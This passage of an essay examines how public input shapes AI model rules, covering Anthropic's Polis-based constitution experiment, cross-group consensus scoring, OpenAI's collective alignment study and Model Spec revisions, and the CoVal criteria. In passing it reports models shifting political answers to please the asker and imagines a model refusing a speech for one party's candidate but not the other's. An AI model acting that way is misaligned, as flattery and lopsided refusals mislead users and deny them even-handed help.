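4. Polis grouped people who had voted alike and found two opinion groups. The organisers kept the statements that did well in both.
5. They reworded each statement so that a model could use it to compare answers. "The AI should do X" became, roughly, "Choose the response that does X most".
6. Anthropic trained one model on the public's list and another on its own, and compared them.

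The people who reword principles and remove or merge duplicates also decide how much each idea counts, because the model draws principles at random. In a list of 50, each principle is used in about 2% of the comparisons. If five of them express nearly the same idea, that idea is used in about 10%.

About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The public's principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Most statements had broad support, but those that ranked the common good above individual liberty, or the reverse, did not have support from both groups.

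In a 2024 paper, Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and others compared the two models. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test of stereotyping. The models had similar leanings on a political opinion survey.

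Public input was associated with less stereotyping and no clear change in political slant. The result on stereotypes is encouraging, but it doesn't show that asking the public caused the improvement. Anthropic's staff might have got the same result by writing the same principles themselves. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, now very old, and a model that passes such a test can still have less visible stereotypes, as GPT-4 did. The political result is less surprising than it looks, because a principle that asks for balance relies on the model to judge which of two answers is more balanced, and a model that already has a political slant will apply it when judging.

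When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added to Claude's constitution a principle on respecting the rights of people with disabilities, which came from the voting experiment. It was one of dozens of principles, and hardly anyone would have opposed it.

### Simple majorities and cross-group agreement

The organisers' fourth step, keeping what both groups liked, is the most important choice in the method. A simple majority counts heads. Polis also offers a measure called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group that agrees:

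$$\text{score} = \frac{a_1}{n_1} \times \frac{a_2}{n_2}$$

Here *a* is the number of people in a group who agree with the statement, and *n* is the number in that group who voted on it. The score is near 1 only if both groups strongly support the statement, and opposition in either group lowers it towards zero.

Take 100 invented voters, 70 in group A and 30 in group B, and four proposed rules for a chatbot:

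| Proposed rule | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All voters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be fair to everyone | 63 of 70 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 90% | 0.81 |
| Refuse to write jokes about religion | 63 of 70 (90%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 66% | 0.09 |
| Say when experts disagree | 42 of 70 (60%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 63% | 0.42 |
| Write any joke that is legal | 7 of 70 (10%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 34% | 0.09 |

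If the developer has room for two rules, a simple majority chooses fairness and the ban on religious jokes. Cross-group agreement chooses fairness and the rule about experts. (Polis adds one to each *a* and two to each *n*, so that a handful of votes can't produce an extreme score. The same two rules still win.)

This method appeals to people worried about political slant because group A, though more than twice as large as group B, can't impose a rule that nine in ten members of group B reject. If the groups roughly match the American left and right, a constitution chosen this way should contain little that either side finds outrageous.

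Requiring cross-group agreement leaves the question of the jokes undecided. People will still ask for them, and the chatbot has to respond somehow, so the developer's existing default stays in place. The company therefore ends up deciding the most contested questions, although those are the ones on which its employees have the least claim to speak for everyone.

This scoring method also protects minorities less reliably than it seems to. Polis forms its groups from voting patterns, not from religion or race. Suppose group B includes five members of a small faith, and a rule offends only them. If the other 25 people in the group like the rule, it has 83% support there and will probably pass. A group can also block a rule that protects somebody else. If 90% of group A but only 20% of group B want the chatbot to treat gay couples like any other couple, the rule scores only 0.18, even though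 it has 69% support overall and would have passed a majority vote.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI showed people answers and tried to work out rules from the ones they liked, rather than asking them for rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

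Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking, and rated criteria that a good answer might meet. OpenAI wrote the prompts with reference to the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave.

To test whether the Spec matched what people wanted, OpenAI gave the same four answers to the reasoning version of GPT-5 and told it to rank them as the Spec required. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about limits on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

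The 80% agreement figure is less informative than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers, two random rankings would agree half the time. An average of 80% could mean either that everybody disagreed with the Spec on one comparison in five or that a fifth of the participants disagreed with it about nearly everything, and each case would need a different remedy. OpenAI also points out that the model that applied the Spec had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the text.

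Next, OpenAI had to turn disagreements into new wording, and it tried two ways:

- **Automated.** A reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranking closer to the participants'.
- **Led by a person.** A researcher read people's choices and reasons and drafted changes. A model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported each draft, contradicted it or did not bear on it.

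The researcher caught things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, the researcher saw that participants would want the model to notice a hint of suicidal intent. But one person can't read a million participants' reasons, so OpenAI expects to need the automated method if it asks many more people.

OpenAI staff then weighed the drafts against safety policy and product work already under way. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

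OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, gives the old and new wording on political content and two proposals that did not go through:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It made an existing rule clearer |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | The risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
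| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

The adopted change most directly affects slant. The earlier wording allowed "general persuasive political content", which a reader could take to cover an essay on taxes but not a speech for a named candidate. Given that ambiguity, a model may write a speech for one party's candidate but refuse to write one for the other's. Under the new wording, the permission applies regardless of the politician, party or campaign, so such a refusal is a clear breach. The new wording keeps the ban on exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them.

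### What became of the changes

The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) came out two months after the study. Under this version, the model should respond to a user who only hints at suicide, for example by saying that everyone might be better off without them, with the same care as to one who mentions it directly. An example that appears to be new says the model should agree to write a paragraph calling "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people outdated and harmful. Both fit what the participants wanted, though other work at OpenAI could have led to the same text. The version still prohibited erotica outside contexts such as science, history and art, but OpenAI said it was exploring how to allow it for adults.

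A year later OpenAI reorganised the whole document under five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* begins with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the others as honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style.

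The rearrangement does not seem to have reversed the 2025 decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The "red lines", OpenAI's most basic commitments, had not changed. In the 2025 version, these include a refusal to let models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, so the reason for rejecting tailored political content still stands.

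But Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI had moved and reworded many passages piecemeal. A participant checking whether a change from the survey had survived would have to compare two very long documents line by line. The new Spec also relies more on the model's judgement. OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. That is probably right for more capable models, but it weakens public input, because a vote can change a sentence in the Spec more easily than a model's judgement.

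The wording of the Spec also does not prove how ChatGPT behaves. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Researchers could test the political change by asking for the same kind of speech for a candidate from each party, before and after the model was trained on the new wording, and counting the refusals. The survey changed the document, but without such a test it is not known whether it made ChatGPT's answers less slanted.

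### Prejudiced majorities

A long-standing objection to letting the public decide is that the public can be prejudiced. If most people in a country dislike a minority, a chatbot that follows their wishes will reflect that prejudice, and Altman's promise of a machine less biased than people would fail.

Developers exclude some rules from public input to keep public prejudice out of their models. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids hateful content about protected groups at its highest level of authority, which neither users nor companies that build on OpenAI's models can override. OpenAI said in its study that public input was less likely to change rules with higher authority. Discrimination law also applies regardless of survey results. In the one experiment that tested whether public input makes a model more prejudiced, the model trained on the public's rules showed less stereotyping than the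 one trained on the company's rules.

That reply works for cases everyone recognises, but someone still has to decide which rules should not be put to a vote. In the Anthropic experiment, moderators removed hateful statements before anyone could endorse them, but one moderator may find a statement about immigration or sex hateful while another considers it ordinary politics. A moderator's bias would then shape the result without showing up in the votes. Publishing the removed statements, with the reasons for removing them, would let people from both parties check for such bias.

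### Who gets asked

A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Surveying ten times as many would reduce that to one point but would still miss anyone the method excludes. The Anthropic experiment included only Americans. OpenAI's participants lived in 19 countries but all read English, which excluded most people in several of those countries. People who don't read English also encounter slant specific to other languages, including from state media in the training text, so they may have complaints that an English reader would not think of.

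OpenAI acknowledges this limitation. A thousand people in 19 countries are a poor sample of the world, but a much better one than the staff of a company in San Francisco. Recruiting participants also makes it harder for an organised campaign group to flood the process with its supporters, as it could in an open online vote.

Still, there is no natural way to weight a global sample. Without weighting, if a third of the participants are American, American views count for a third of the result. Weighting by population would give India and China far more influence, and weighting by use of ChatGPT would favour rich countries. The cross-group method helps only if the groups it finds are the ones that matter.

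### Who keeps control

In a response to OpenAI's essay, a blogger pointed out that the company had promised to spread access to AI, its benefits and influence over it, but not ownership (timboucher.ca, 2023). In his account, people with influence can only make suggestions, while owners decide what to build and who profits.

OpenAI's study supports his factual claims. The company chose the prompts, supplied the answers that people ranked, interpreted the results with its own model, drafted the changes and decided which to accept. Participants could not propose subjects, and none of the prompts covered who picks the raters.

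Many participants favoured tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected it, which makes this a good case for judging whether the company's veto is a fault. Participants looked at one conversation at a time, where it is helpful for a model to write a leaflet that suits its reader. The danger appears only when somebody orders ten million leaflets, each playing on a different reader's fears. OpenAI concedes that its study was not designed to bring out such wider effects. The company therefore had a sound reason to overrule its participants, and it gave that reason in public.

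A veto with reasons is better than a secret one, but OpenAI's would have been more convincing if the company had explained the danger to the same people and asked them again. If they had changed their minds, the rule would have had public support, and if they had not, OpenAI would have known that it was overruling a considered view. The company says it wants future studies to give people more context and more time to deliberate. A developer could also commit in advance, for example by naming the defaults for which it will follow a study's results unless a published safety rule forbids it.

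### Vague agreement

People who disagree about politics can often agree on a vague rule because each side reads its own meaning into it. That is why "Be fair" won the invented vote above, and the principles about balance that both groups supported in the Anthropic experiment have the same weakness. OpenAI found this problem in its own Spec. One line says that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and OpenAI notes that different readings of this line lead to different rankings of the same answers.

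Showing people answers instead of principles avoids some of this difficulty, because it is hard to be vague about which of four answers is best. *CoVal*, the follow-up study by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), shows how the difficulty returns later. They cleaned the criteria that OpenAI's participants had written themselves or rated from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. These criteria often conflicted with one another. The researchers published the full list and a short version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt.

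In one prompt, an imaginary manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants gave positive ratings both to stating a clear moral objection and to keeping a neutral tone that does not scold, two preferences that can conflict. The short list gives sensible advice but includes neither. Under it, the model should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women in leadership, and not encourage advertising for men only.

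Participants on average wanted the model to present arguments for and against the claim that a universal basic income would help the American economy, and not to take a side. The short list follows this average preference, so it leaves out the views of anyone who wanted a one-sided answer. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant views among the people they asked.

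The full list has its own oddities, because somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts. The researchers used this formula:

$$\text{weight} = \text{average rating} \times \sqrt[4]{\text{number of people who rated it}}$$

Participants did not see the criteria that others had written, so only the author rated each of those. If 16 people give a supplied criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person writes and rates 10 gets the same weight. This could usefully protect unusual concerns, or it could give too much influence to people with unreasonable views. The researchers published the data partly so that others could try different formulas.

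To test whether the scores also predict what people like, they had 982 people in a new round rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, the participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. So even criteria written by the public predict a crowd's taste much better than an individual's. A model trained to maximise such a score would suit the average participant but often give individual users answers they don't like.

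### Letting each user decide

If no default suits everyone, a developer can let people set the model's behaviour themselves, as Altman hoped in 2023. Suppose 60% of users want a chatbot to lay out both sides of a political question and 40% want it to argue with them. Any single default would disappoint at least 40% of users. A setting could satisfy nearly all of them, and nobody would have to define neutrality for everyone else.

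OpenAI warned from the start, in its 2023 essay, that customisation taken to the extreme would produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Researchers later found that models change their political answers to suit the person asking, which supports the warning. If a setting is designed to do this, each user may consider the chatbot unbiased, because people rarely notice a slant that matches their own.

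According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 Spec lets users and developers explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. So a model asked for the conservative case against a carbon tax should make that case well. But if someone mentions being a conservative and asks whether a carbon tax is a good idea, the model should give the same answer it would give a progressive.

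This is a good rule, but it is hard to apply. The same Spec tells the model to use past conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. A user who has asked for the conservative case forty times has arguably stated a preference, but the model still has to guess whether the next question is different. Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning that a model that aims at immediate approval fails people when they most need its help, while one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. To avoid both, the Spec tells the model to raise what the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to the user.

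Users also have less control than the term "user control" suggests. In OpenAI's system, instructions from a developer (a company that builds a product on the model) outrank those from the user, and OpenAI notes that users may not know about them. Someone using a news app's chatbot may therefore get the perspective the app's owner chose. OpenAI promises more openness in its own products and encourages other companies to do the same, but does not require it.

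Even in ChatGPT, someone has to set the limits on what users can choose, and the 2023 essay argued that the public should help set those too. Settings also do little for people who never open them. OpenAI calls a model's defaults "powerful", and it has suggested, as a compromise, that the public help write several defaults, each reflecting different values. Fewer people would then be left with a default that doesn't reflect their values. The disagreement would shift from which default is right to which one new users should see first.

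The people at risk from a model's bias are often not its users. When an employer screens résumés with a language model, the employer sets the instructions, but the result affects the applicants. The same is true when a lender, landlord or court uses one. An employer free to choose the model's values could choose ones that exclude women with career breaks and still be satisfied with the product. Applicants can't change the model's settings, so they depend on rules made by others, and a public process at least gives them a chance to be consulted.
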